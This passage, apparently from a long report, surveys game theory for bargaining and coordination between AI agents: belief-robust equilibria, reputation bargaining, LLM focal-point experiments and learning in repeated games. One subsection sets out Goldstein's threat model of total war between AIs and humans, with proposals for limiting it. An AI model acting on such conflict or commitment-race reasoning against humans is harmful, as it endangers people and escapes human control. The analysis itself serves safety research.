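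- A level-0 player believes that the payoffs are quite different from those in the table, in such a way that following the turn-taking plan is the only rational thing to do.
- A level-1 player is 99% sure that the payoffs are those in the table and that the opponent is at level 0. The remaining 1% goes to what a level-0 player believes.
- A level-2 player has the same beliefs, except that the opponent in the 99% case is at level 1, and so on upwards.

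A level-1 player expects the opponent to take turns. If the payoffs are those in the table, taking turns is a best reply, because it is an equilibrium. If level 0 is right about the payoffs, taking turns is the only best reply. It is therefore the only best plan overall. A level-2 player can work this out and reaches the same conclusion, as do players at higher levels.

If we replace the 1% with a much smaller number, players at level 50 are nearly certain of the true payoffs, nearly certain that the other is nearly certain, and so on for fifty steps. Taking turns is the only rationalizable plan for each of them. But the series could also have started with a level-0 player for whom permanent fighting was the only rational plan. Players at level 50 of that series would agree about the payoffs just as closely, but they would fight forever.

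The general result covers every feasible combination of payoffs strictly inside the individually rational set. In repeated fight or relinquish, this means every point inside the triangle, such as (6, 3). If the players are patient enough, a slight change in their beliefs leaves each with a single rationalizable plan, and both expect payoffs arbitrarily close to (6, 3). Weinstein and Yildiz call this an unrefinable folk theorem. A refinement can narrow the predictions when there are several equilibria, but when only one outcome is rationalizable, any refinement that gives a prediction must give that outcome.

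The same thing happens in Rubinstein's alternating-offers model. If the discount factor is 0.9, subgame perfection implies that the players agree immediately and the first proposer gets about 53%. But under some nearby beliefs, the only rationalizable outcome is that the players refuse each other's offers for twenty rounds and then agree to give the first proposer 10%. Each player is almost certain from the start that this will happen, even though the delay shrinks the pie to 12% of its original value. Slight changes in belief can therefore determine both how much the players waste and how they divide what is left.

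### How small is a small change?

In these theorems, a change is small if it barely affects the players' beliefs up to some finite order. First-order beliefs are about the payoffs, second-order beliefs are about both the payoffs and the other player's first-order beliefs, and so on. The order can be as high as one likes, but beliefs beyond it can change completely.

Suppose an analyst has measured the first fifty orders of two agents' beliefs, with a slight error. The measurements fit a game in which the payoffs are common knowledge, and a refinement predicts that the agents will take turns. They also fit a pair of agents for whom permanent fighting is the only rationalizable plan. The analyst cannot confirm the prediction without ruling out that second pair, and measuring another fifty orders would leave the same problem. The analyst can rely only on predictions that hold in every equilibrium.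 In repeated fight or relinquish, for example, neither player will expect less than their minmax payoff of 2 per round. The analyst can also predict that both players will fight in a single meeting, since small doubts about the payoffs do not change which action is better.

This is a strong result about what an analyst can verify, but it does not show that the unusual beliefs are likely. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that the types in their proofs are complicated and hard to connect to anything economists normally measure. An analyst with good reason to think such types are rare could still make a probabilistic prediction.

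Under another reasonable definition, from Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris, a change is small only if the players are very likely to be in the original game, as judged before anyone receives any information. Neither version of the e-mail game is a small change in this sense, because conditions are fair only half the time. With this definition, a small change can make holding back the only rationalizable choice in the attack game, but no small change can make attacking the only one.

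Weinstein and Yildiz consider that definition appropriate when players receive signals from a source whose workings are common knowledge. They are concerned with cases where players have beliefs about each other but no such source. A first meeting between agents from rival developers seems closer to these cases, although two agents trained on similar data might share more of a starting point than the theorem allows for.

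### When some things are beyond doubt

The proofs also need a wide range of possible payoffs. The 2007 theorem has a richness condition, which requires each action to be strictly dominant under some payoffs that common knowledge does not rule out. In a single round of fight or relinquish, it would require that relinquishing could conceivably be the better action whatever the other player did. Weinstein and Yildiz relax the condition somewhat for repeated games. Even if players have common knowledge that they are in a repeated game with a certain discount factor, doubts about the payoffs of a single round are enough to determine their play for as many rounds as one likes.

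Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, argues that richness is an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings, because a prediction does not have to survive doubts about facts that are beyond doubt. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, identifies exactly when the structure theorem holds without richness in games where players move in sequence.

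In one of Wang's examples, player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 2, or enter. After entry, both choose left or right without seeing the other's choice. If they match, each gets 3. If they do not, player 2 gets nothing and player 1 gets a number ω after choosing left or −ω after choosing right. Player 1 knows ω, which is in fact 0. At the start, both players believe that ω is 0, believe that the other believes it, and so on. The predictions depend on which other values they have not absolutely ruled out.

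| Values of ω not ruled out | Predictions |
|---|---|
| 0 | Player 1 may stay out, go left or go right, and player 2 may go left or right |
| 0 and 4 | Player 1 enters and both go left |
| 0, 4 and −4 | The same as in the first row, and a small change in beliefs can make any of these strategies the only rationalizable one |

If ω were 4, player 1 would enter and go left whatever player 2 did. If player 2 suspected this, player 2 would go left. If player 1 suspected that player 2 suspected it, player 1 would go left too, and so on. When 4 is the only alternative value of ω, all such suspicions lead the players left, so a small doubt about ω narrows the prediction. If −4 is also possible, an equally strong chain of suspicions leads them right, and the doubt no longer narrows the prediction.

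Whether there is one robust prediction or many therefore depends on a value of ω that neither player believes in. An analyst would have to know which possibilities the agents had ruled out entirely and which they only considered very unlikely.

Wang derives another sharp prediction from players' doubts about who can see whose choice. Suppose the players of Bach or Stravinsky believe that they are choosing simultaneously. They have ruled out that the Bach lover can see the Stravinsky lover's choice, but not that the Stravinsky lover can see the Bach lover's. Then the only robust prediction is that both go to Bach. A Stravinsky lover who saw the other go to Bach would follow, so a Bach lover who suspects that the other is watching goes to Bach, and this suspicion spreads through the higher orders of belief as before. If either player might be able to see the other, each could still choose either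 concert, so they may end up at different ones.

An agent might therefore gain from the possibility that its commitment is visible first, even if nobody thinks it is. This would be another reason to hurry in a commitment race. However, Wang's result does not apply directly to Chicken, because it assumes players are indifferent between all the ways of failing to coordinate, whereas in Chicken a collision is much worse than both players yielding.

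In the standard Beer-Quiche example, fixing some of what the players know can also lead to a prediction about whether they will fight. A bully decides whether to fight a stranger, who may be tough or weak, after seeing what the stranger orders for breakfast. Tough strangers prefer beer and weak ones prefer quiche, but neither kind wants a fight. The bully wants to fight only a weak stranger. Both players initially believe that the bully does not know which kind of stranger this is, but Wang leaves open the possibility that the bully does know.

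If the stranger has a less than one-half chance of being weak, the only robust prediction is that both kinds of stranger order beer and the bully leaves them alone. If the chance is higher, a weak stranger may order either breakfast, and the bully may fight even someone who orders beer. The range of predictions is narrower than before in both cases, but whether a fight is possible still depends on the prior.

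### Bargaining with someone who may be stubborn

Economists have also obtained sharp predictions by assuming a small chance that a bargainer is not rational in the usual sense. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) suppose that each of two players may be stubborn. A stubborn player always demands the same share and accepts nothing less. An AI that had irrevocably committed to a demand would behave the same way.

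A rational player can pretend to be stubborn and hope that the other gives in. If both do this, they enter a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to concede while delay reduces the value of any agreement. Wars of attrition usually have many equilibria, but only one remains when a player might really be stubborn.

Suppose two agents each demand 60% of a resource, and each discounts the future at 10% a year. An agent that gives in gets 40%, so it loses about 4% of the resource by waiting a year. It gains 20% if the other agent gives in first, so it is willing to keep waiting only if the other gives in at a rate of 4/20, or 0.2 per year. Both must therefore give in at this rate.

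If each agent has a 1% chance of being stubborn, only stubborn agents are still holding out after about 23 years. Rational agents each expect 40% of the value, the same as they could have had by giving in at once, and delay destroys the rest. If both agents discounted the future at 5% instead, they would give in half as fast, and delay would destroy the same fraction of the value.

Suppose that one agent is less likely to be stubborn than the other. If it conceded at the same rate from the beginning, it would take longer to convince the other that it was stubborn. Abreu and Gul show that both agents must become certain of each other's stubbornness at the same moment, so the agent less likely to be stubborn has to concede immediately with some probability. When the agents' demands and discount rates are the same, that probability depends only on the ratio of their chances of being stubborn.

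| Chance that agent 1 is stubborn | Chance that agent 2 is stubborn | Who may give in at once | Expected shares if rational (agent 1, agent 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | Neither | 40%, 40% |
| 1% | 0.5% | Agent 2, with probability 50% | 50%, 40% |
| 1% | 0.1% | Agent 2, with probability 90% | 58%, 40% |
| 0.1% | 1% | Agent 1, with probability 90% | 40%, 58% |

The results would be the same if all the chances in the table were a thousand times smaller. An observer who knew that stubborn agents were extremely rare would still not know who was likely to win, because that depends on which agent was less likely to be stubborn.

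The ratio of the agents' chances of being stubborn matters less when their demands differ. Suppose that agent 2's stubborn type demands only 50%, while agent 1's still demands 60%. Agent 1 would now get more by giving in, so it loses more by waiting, and agent 2 must concede faster to keep agent 1 willing to wait. Agent 2 therefore builds a reputation for stubbornness faster when it holds out. If agent 2 is a tenth as likely as agent 1 to be stubborn, agent 2 is still the weaker side when agent 1's chance of being stubborn is 1%, but agent 1 is the weaker side when that chance is below 1 in 10,000.

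Abreu and Gul use this effect to derive a prediction that hardly depends on the exact prior. If there are stubborn types with many different demands, and both players' chances of being stubborn approach zero at the same rate, delay disappears and the players divide the resource in inverse proportion to their discount rates. Equally patient agents each get half, and an agent that discounts at 5% a year gets two thirds against one that discounts at 10%.

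Unlike in Rubinstein's model, it does not matter exactly when each player can make offers, provided that both can do so often. But the timing might matter if the stubborn types are different. Abreu and Gul give the example of a type that demands a certain share but would accept 80% of it.

### How far the prediction rests on the prior

Abreu and Pearce applied the same idea to repeated games with enforceable contracts, where a folk theorem otherwise allows many divisions. When there is a small chance that a player is one of many stubborn types, the payoffs approach those in Nash's 1953 theory of threats. In that theory, each player first chooses how to act until there is a deal, and the Nash bargaining solution then divides what a deal adds to the payoffs from those actions.

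In fight or relinquish, fighting is the better threat for each player whatever the other threatens. The payoffs without a deal are therefore (2, 2), and the players should agree on 5 each, which reduces the triangle of possible outcomes to a single point. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce later supported the same solution with a different argument, based on a suggestion that Nash had made but not pursued.

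The prediction depends on the contracts. Abreu and Pearce note that folk theorems survive in repeated games without contracts even if players may be stubborn, because once both players have revealed that they are rational, they are back in the original game with all its equilibria.

The result also depends on the assumption that stubborn types truthfully announce at the start exactly which strategy they will follow, whereas a rational player can make a false announcement. *Indeterminacy of Reputation Effects in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Wolitzky, 2011) examines what happens when stubborn types are not assumed to be truthful.

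Wolitzky begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. Each player may be a tough type who defects and demands 1 until the other agrees. If this is the only non-rational type, rational players get 1 each, however unlikely the type is. Wolitzky then adds a soft type, who also defects and demands 1 but gives in at some random time. If one in ten non-rational players is tough and the rest are soft, almost any efficient division is possible in equilibrium, with one player getting anything from just over 0.1 to just under 1.9 and the other getting the rest of the total of 2.

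The soft types make imitating a tough type unprofitable. A player who faces a tough demand holds out, hoping the opponent is soft. With a discount rate of 10% a year, it can be worth holding out for 23 years, by which time a payoff has lost nine tenths of its value. A rational player would therefore rather accept a poor deal at the start than pretend to be tough. The total chance of meeting a non-rational player can be as small as before, since only the mix of tough and soft types has changed.

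Some evidence suggests that real bargainers are more varied than the basic model assumes. In laboratory tests of Abreu and Gul's model, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, found that subjects imitated the stubborn types the experimenters introduced. They also found evidence of other types, who opened with accommodating demands.

Wolitzky proves the general result for any prior over non-rational types. One can always add new types, keeping the total probability of non-rational types the same, so that almost every efficient, individually rational division becomes an equilibrium outcome. This lowers the probability of each original type by no more than a fixed factor, which does not depend on the original prior. To predict how two superintelligent agents would divide something, an analyst using this theory would therefore need to know both that some agents may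 be stubborn and how likely each agent thought an apparently immovable opponent was to give in eventually.

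## Focal points in human and AI coordination

People often coordinate without knowing much about each other's beliefs. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people to name heads or tails, imagining that they would win a prize if an unseen partner named the same side. Of the 42 who answered, 36 said heads. Two people drawn at random from that group would match about 75% of the time, even though the prize for matching on tails was the same. Schelling argued that each person looks for an option that the other will expect them to choose, and that some options stand out enough for this to work. He called these options focal points.

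### Why the payoffs leave salience out

Relabelling the actions leaves the game unchanged because their names don't affect the payoffs. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, illustrate this with a version of Schelling's question in which players win by naming different sides of the coin. Swapping "heads" and "tails" for one of the two players turns the original game into this one, so a theory that ignores labels must treat the two games alike. People find them very different, because everyone can say heads in the original, but two strangers have no equally obvious way to decide who says heads and who says tails in the new version.

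Players who ignored the labels on n options could only choose at random, so they would match one time in n. Harsanyi and Selten accepted this kind of result when they required their theory to depend only on a game's mathematical structure. People do better than this, and we can't explain why without knowing what they notice.

### Small conflicts of interest

Schelling thought that focal points would also help players who prefer different outcomes. Another of his questions was a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky. Player A would get $3 and player B $2 if both named heads, and the amounts were reversed if both named tails. Sixteen of the 22 people in A's position and 15 of the 22 in B's chose heads, so a random pair would match 58% of the time.

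Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that a tiny conflict of interest can undo most of the benefit of a focal point. They asked people to imagine that they and a stranger would each win $100 if both chose the same one of two Chicago skyscrapers, the famous Sears Tower or the little-known AT&T Building. Nine in ten chose the Sears Tower, which gives a random pair an 82% chance of matching. When matching on one building paid the first player $101 and the second $100, and matching on the other paid the reverse, the chance fell to 52%.

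They also ran a version for real money, in which the options were X and Y. If both players chose X, player 2 received the larger amount, and if both chose Y, player 1 did.

| Payoffs from matching | Player 1s who chose X | Player 2s who chose X | Chance that a random pair matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

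When the payoffs differed by 10 cents, people coordinated less often than they would have by tossing coins, because most chose the option that favoured the other player. With larger differences, most people chose the option that favoured themselves, and so again failed to coordinate.

Crawford and colleagues suggest that people reason only a step or two ahead. A player guesses what someone acting on instinct would do and responds to that, or goes one step further and responds to a player who reasons this way. On this account, labels matter only when the payoffs are tied. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* calls that conclusion too extreme, citing another experiment with 33 games in which interests conflicted. Some of the experiment's results fitted only step-by-step reasoning, and others fitted only focal points.

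Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes made people match on the salient label more often when their interests coincided, but made no difference when their payoffs were unequal. A contest between superintelligent agents over territory or energy would resemble the second case, with very high stakes and unequal payoffs.

### Which division seems fair

Unlike the players in these experiments, bargainers can usually talk, and the options that stand out tend to be divisions that someone can defend as fair. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (1982), Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had pairs of people bargain over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a personal prize, which was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. If they failed to agree, neither got anything. Each player could win only their own prize or nothing, so a player who cared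 only about winning should have wanted as many tickets as possible. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions therefore both give each player 50 tickets, whatever the players know about each other's prizes.

In practice, the agreements depended heavily on what the players knew. When the $5 player did not know the other's prize, agreements clustered around a 50:50 split of the tickets. When the $5 player did know it, a second cluster appeared in which that player got 80 tickets and the other got 20, giving each expected winnings of $4. If one player insists on equal tickets and the other on equal expected winnings, they are much like two advocates of rival bargaining solutions.

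Not every kind of equality had this effect. In an earlier experiment with Michael Malouf, Roth and Murnighan stated the prizes in chips, which were worth different amounts of money to the two players. Agreements did not move towards equal chips when players learned how many chips the other could win. People evidently thought equal money was a reasonable demand but considered equal chips irrelevant, even though the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

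Such standards can also be quite easy to instil. In *Focal Points and Bargaining* (1993), Ken Binmore and colleagues had groups of subjects practise against computer opponents that steered each group towards a different division, such as the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution or equal gains. The subjects then bargained with each other. Their agreements shifted as they played, so the study is partly about how conventions form through repetition, but the groups did not all arrive at the same division. Afterwards, subjects tended to describe the division their own group had settled on as fair.

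Whole societies differ too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. When Joseph Henrich and colleagues studied this game in 15 small-scale societies, in work published in 2005, the average offer ranged from about a quarter of the sum, among groups such as the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, to well over half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. In two New Guinea societies, people often rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. Offers also depend on what the proposer expects the other player to reject, so they are an imperfect measure of what people consider fair. Still, an even split is clearly not equally obvious to all humans.

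### How well language models match each other

Ballestero and colleagues tested 301 people and 16 large language models. Each subject answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. Some subjects could give any answer, some had to match another subject to win, and some had to differ from one. The table shows the share of pairs that gave the same answer.

| | Any answer will do | Matching wins | Differing wins |
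|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Pairs drawn from all 16 models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models matched much more often than people did, even when the two models came from different developers. Some of this is because the models are similar, since they often gave the same answer when they had no reason to. But they also changed their answers when they had to match. The share of their answers that were 1 rose from 6% when any number would do to 79% in the matching game. For letters, half of their answers in the matching game were E, the most common letter in English text, although it was only their fifth most common answer otherwise.

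The models' similarity hurt them when they had to give different answers. Two copies gave the same answer 27% of the time, even though most of the models explicitly reasoned that they should pick something obscure. When Ballestero and colleagues had most of the same models list up to 100 answers and pick one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time, so the models could have done better. Copies playing fight or relinquish would face the same difficulty.

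Newer models may have largely overcome this. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing against copies of themselves, and varied the order of the options so that habitually choosing the first one could not help. They scored each model from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. In games that reward players for choosing differently, several small models scored below −0.5, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. It scored lower in Bach or Stravinsky, between 0.47 and 0.60.

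### Whether models and people notice the same things

Members of a group can agree on an option that no outsider would choose. In Ballestero and colleagues' matching game, the athlete named most often was Michael Jordan among people and LeBron James among the models.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, studied such differences in more than 20 models. They reused 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their measure of agreement is 1 when everyone chooses at random and equals the number of options when everyone chooses the same one. The scores for trying to match a partner were as follows.

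| | People | Llama models (Meta) | Qwen models (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam questions | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham questions | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Each model column pools answers from a single model family. When Aharon and colleagues mixed families, the models still did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones.

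People and models differed on individual questions in ways that the averages don't show. When asked to match on one of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever came first in the list. When Aharon and colleagues advised the models to pick the option most unlike the rest, they almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. The models then scored 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88, but a person and a model would hardly ever have matched. Another question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People chose money, while the models most often chose chocolate, or the "nothing" option when advised to look for the odd one out.

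Adding a model to a human group can therefore make coordination worse. When Aharon and colleagues mixed answers from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B with human ones, the agreement score fell by 0.54 on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 on the Nottingham ones. Telling the model to think like a local reduced these drops to 0.09 and 0.49. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first item in the list, even though the experimenters had shuffled it.

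### When the models' interests diverge

Aharon and colleagues also used a game called the Bargaining Table, in which two players divide discs of different values on a board where each player has a home square. Without talking, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. An obvious focal point is to give each disc to the player whose home square is nearer.

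The table compares four kinds of player 1, each matched against the choices students made as player 2 in an earlier experiment. The figures are totals over ten games.

| Player 1 | Player 1's total | Player 2's total | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

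The discs were worth 104 in all, so two students lost about half of what was available by clashing or needlessly conceding discs. GPT-oss-120B did better for itself and left its human partners better off. A player who claimed everything did better still, but at the students' expense. The penalty for a clash is so small in this game that claiming a disc is worthwhile whenever the chance that the other player will concede it is above one in seven. If both players claimed everything, each would lose 20.8. The nearest-square rule is an equilibrium when both players are sure to follow it, but these students did not follow it reliably enough to make it player 1's best choice.

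*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each built around a simple game. Two copies of the same model reached the best joint outcome in 80% of scenarios that only required them to match. In scenarios with the structure of Bach or Stravinsky, they chose the same option only 47% of the time, slightly less often than if they had tossed coins. The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, reached 68%. In the pure matching scenarios, shuffling the options lowered success by about 10 percentage points, so some of the agreement depended on the order in which the options were listed. Rival agents might not see their options in the same order, or as a list at all.

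Models may also fail to find compromises that seem natural to people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that GPT-4, a much older model, chose its preferred option in every round of a repeated Bach or Stravinsky game, where people typically learn to take turns.

### Shared text and missing symmetries

These results give some support to the view that AI systems trained on human writing inherit common focal points. Models from different developers match each other's choices more often than people do, and they can identify the numbers, places and dates that people find special. If later systems keep this ability, two superintelligent agents might both treat a river as a natural border and an equal split as a natural bargain. But the support is weakest where interests conflict, as they do over borders and splits, because any border or split is better for one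 side than some alternative.

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AIs and humans may lack the focal points needed to keep a war limited. Goldstein represents the choice between limited and total war with the following payoffs.

| | Humans wage total war | Humans wage limited war |
|---|---|---|
| AIs wage total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| AIs wage limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

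This is a stag hunt in which restraint is worth trying only if the other side is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. The two sides must also agree on where the limits lie, which the table leaves out. Schelling observed that combatants have tended to settle on conspicuous limits, such as a coast or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Agreeing to use only a little gas or a few small nuclear weapons would be harder than agreeing to use none.

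According to Goldstein, limits on warfare usually need some symmetry between the sides. Each army spares the other's civilians partly to protect its own. AIs may have no civilians, since any general-purpose system could take part in the fighting. They may also have no cities or territory, and their data centres may be in human cities, where attacking them would kill many people. Biological weapons would not harm AIs, so a mutual ban would protect only humans. Retaliating in kind is also difficult when one side can do nothing equivalent to what the other has done.

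Inherited focal points only partly solve this problem. A system trained on human text would easily recognise the distinction between soldiers and civilians, but it might have nothing comparable to civilians for humans to spare in return. Goldstein therefore proposes changing the situation rather than the AI's knowledge. One proposal, borrowed from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a list of prices that matches each human city to a particular cluster of computers. Another is to give AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica.

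The argument is less worrying for two AI systems facing each other, because both might have data centres and power stations to protect. Goldstein also restricts it to AIs whose power is roughly comparable to humanity's. A far stronger system would have little to fear from a war with humans, and so little reason to look for limits. But rival superintelligent agents that were built very differently could have the same problem if one depended on a few large installations and the other on millions of scattered copies.

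### Predicting what an unfamiliar agent will notice

Schelling doubted that anyone could identify focal points by deduction alone, and compared the attempt to proving formally that a joke must be funny. Researchers have since proposed some general principles. Sarit Kraus and colleagues suggested in 2000 that people favour an option that is the only one to have or lack some property, or that is at the centre or an extreme.

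These principles narrow the choice only once it is settled which properties count. One of the Nottingham questions offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People tended to choose 2000, the only year outside the 1900s. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime. When asked to think like someone from Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year the local football club won the league. Each of these years has a property that the others on the list lack, and with enough ingenuity one could find such a property for any option on any list.

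A more formal approach is to ask which options an agent could tell apart. Aharon and colleagues show that players can have a unique focal point even if they find different things salient, provided that they see the same symmetries. If a bag holds four identical red balls and one blue ball, an agent that prefers red still has no way to single out a particular red ball, so both players can settle on the blue one. This would hold even for an alien agent, as long as it could not tell the red balls apart. If it could detect slight differences in their weight, the heaviest red ball might stand out more than the blue one. Aharon and colleagues also point out that players may not have a unique focal point if they find different options most salient.

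Two agents could still rank options differently if they used a seemingly objective measure of simplicity, such as the length of the shortest computer program that picks out each option, because that length depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters little for very complicated objects, but it can easily reverse the order of a few simple ones. Candidates for a focal point are usually simple, so the agents would first have to agree on a language.

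Researchers can measure salience in agents that already exist, but they have to test the agent in the game itself, because its ordinary preferences can be a poor guide. The models of Ballestero and colleagues converged on the number 1 when they had to match, which could not have been predicted just from how often they named it when any number would do. Nobody can run that test on an agent that has not been built, and tests on its predecessors will help only to the extent that it notices the same things they do.

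## Whether learning and training lead agents to the same equilibrium

Agents that start with different expectations may come to share the same ones through experience. Two agents can learn about each other while they play, or each can learn how to bargain during training, before they meet. Either way, it matters whether they reach an equilibrium and whether anyone could have predicted which one.

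### Learning from each other's play

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat a game forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the other's strategy, plays whatever is best given those beliefs, and uses Bayes' rule to update them on new evidence. Kalai and Lehrer assumed that each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. They proved that, under this assumption, the players' predictions eventually become accurate and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

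Suppose player 1 in repeated fight or relinquish is willing to take turns, starts by fighting, and punishes any deviation by fighting forever. Player 2 thinks player 1 may follow this strategy or may fight in every round regardless. Player 1 fights in the first round in both cases, so player 2 can find out which strategy it faces only by relinquishing, which means giving up a payoff of 2. The table shows how patient player 2 must be for relinquishing to be worthwhile.

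| Player 2's prior probability that player 1 will take turns | Lowest δ at which player 2 relinquishes first |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.86 |
| 1% | 0.985 |

With a δ of 0.95, a player 2 who starts at 10% relinquishes, sees player 1 do the same in the next round, and takes turns from then on. A player 2 who starts at 1% fights. Player 1 then fights forever, as player 2 expected, so player 2 never discovers that they could have taken turns. If player 1's prior also allows for what player 2 does, both cases meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition and end in equilibrium, but both players do much better by taking turns. The outcome therefore still depends on the prior, because players learn only about the situations they reach.

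The theorem also holds only if the game goes on forever. In *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, Sandroni and Werlang show that the same condition does not guarantee even approximate equilibrium play in a long but finite game.

### How hard it is to have a grain of truth

A player cannot learn to predict every strategy an opponent might use. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) points out that for any method of predicting an opponent's next action, there is an opponent that defeats it. This opponent goes left whenever the method gives "left" a probability of one half or less, and otherwise goes right, so the method never gives the action the opponent takes a probability above one half. Players must therefore leave some strategies out of their priors, possibly including the one the other player is using.

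In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other chooses heads with some fixed probability, and estimates that probability from past rounds. The best response to almost any estimate is to choose one side with certainty and switch sides whenever the estimate crosses a threshold. So neither player chooses heads with a fixed probability, and each uses a strategy that the other considered impossible.

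Nachbar shows that this difficulty is widespread. He supposes that players expect one another to use "conventional" strategies, such as those that remember only the last few rounds or can be described by a short computer program. The conventional set must not favour either player or depend on the payoffs, and it must include trivial variants of its members, such as the same strategy with the actions swapped. Nachbar proves that in Bach or Stravinsky and matching pennies, no beliefs let both players learn to predict every conventional strategy while also each having a conventional strategy as a best response. The same holds in every game where neither player has a weakly dominant action (one that is never worse than any alternative), if the players are impatient enough.

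When the limit is on complexity, the reason is that a strategy that fully exploits the ability to predict every opponent up to that limit must itself exceed it. Greater intelligence does not obviously help, because an agent that can model more complicated opponents is also more complicated to model. Nachbar concludes only that caution and rationality do not guarantee that learning will succeed, not that it will usually fail.

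Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar's condition requires players to be able to learn to predict opponents they will never meet. For example, a player who always goes to Bach must be able to learn that the other always goes to Stravinsky, even though such an opponent would give up company every evening. Norman requires only that players can learn to predict opponents who do the best they can given their own beliefs.

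This removes the obstacle in many games with several equilibria. Norman's test finds the best payoff a player can get by choosing one action when the other player responds in their own best interest. The conflict between learning and optimising remains only if this payoff is below the minmax payoff for every player. In Bach or Stravinsky, the payoff is 2 and the minmax payoff is two thirds. In fight or relinquish, both payoffs are 2. In Chicken, a player who holds firm gets their best possible payoff if the other responds in their own interest. Matching pennies is the only one of these games where the payoff is below the minmax payoff, because an opponent who responds in their own interest always wins.

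A more radical proposal is to give up full priors. *Fixed points in mortal population games* discusses infra-Bayesianism, an approach from AI alignment research in which an agent can have a partial model of its opponent and leave the rest open. Such an agent may not need a grain of truth in the usual sense.

### When players cannot learn to predict each other

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) examines a version of matching pennies in which learning fails for almost any payoffs. A and B play once a day. If their pennies match, B buys A a prize, and otherwise A buys B one. If every prize were a dollar, the only equilibrium would be for both to choose heads half the time. Foster and Young instead make the prize an ice cream cone, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which sides the players choose, and neither player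 knows how much the other likes each one.

Assume first that the players care only about the current day. If A expects B to choose tails, A chooses tails. But if B is good at predicting, B foresees this and chooses heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. So if both predict well, at least one would have to choose at random.

A rational player chooses at random only when exactly indifferent. Suppose B values a coke at 1, chips at 1.2 and having to buy either of A's prizes at −1. B is then indifferent only if B expects A to choose heads with a probability of exactly 11/21. B's prediction depends on B's initial beliefs and the record of play so far. After ten days, only finitely many records are possible, so B has only finitely many possible predictions. But B's tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the chance that one of those predictions makes B exactly indifferent is zero. The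 same is true of A. Neither player therefore randomizes, and on any given day at least one of them is predicting badly.

Foster and Young prove a similar result for players who look ahead, in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives every action some probability. Each payoff shifts by a small random amount before the first round, and players see only their own payoffs. They are perfectly rational, may have any discount factors below 1, and may learn from past actions in any way they like. If the shifts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs at least one player will certainly never learn to predict the other, and play will certainly not come close to a Nash equilibrium. Learning to predict means that the average squared error shrinks to zero, which allows for occasional mistakes.

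Multiplicity does not cause this failure. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium when payoffs are known. Bach or Stravinsky has several, yet two people who have met at Bach for a year can predict each other almost perfectly. The theorem therefore adds a separate reason why rational agents may be unable to predict one another, mainly in situations of pure conflict.

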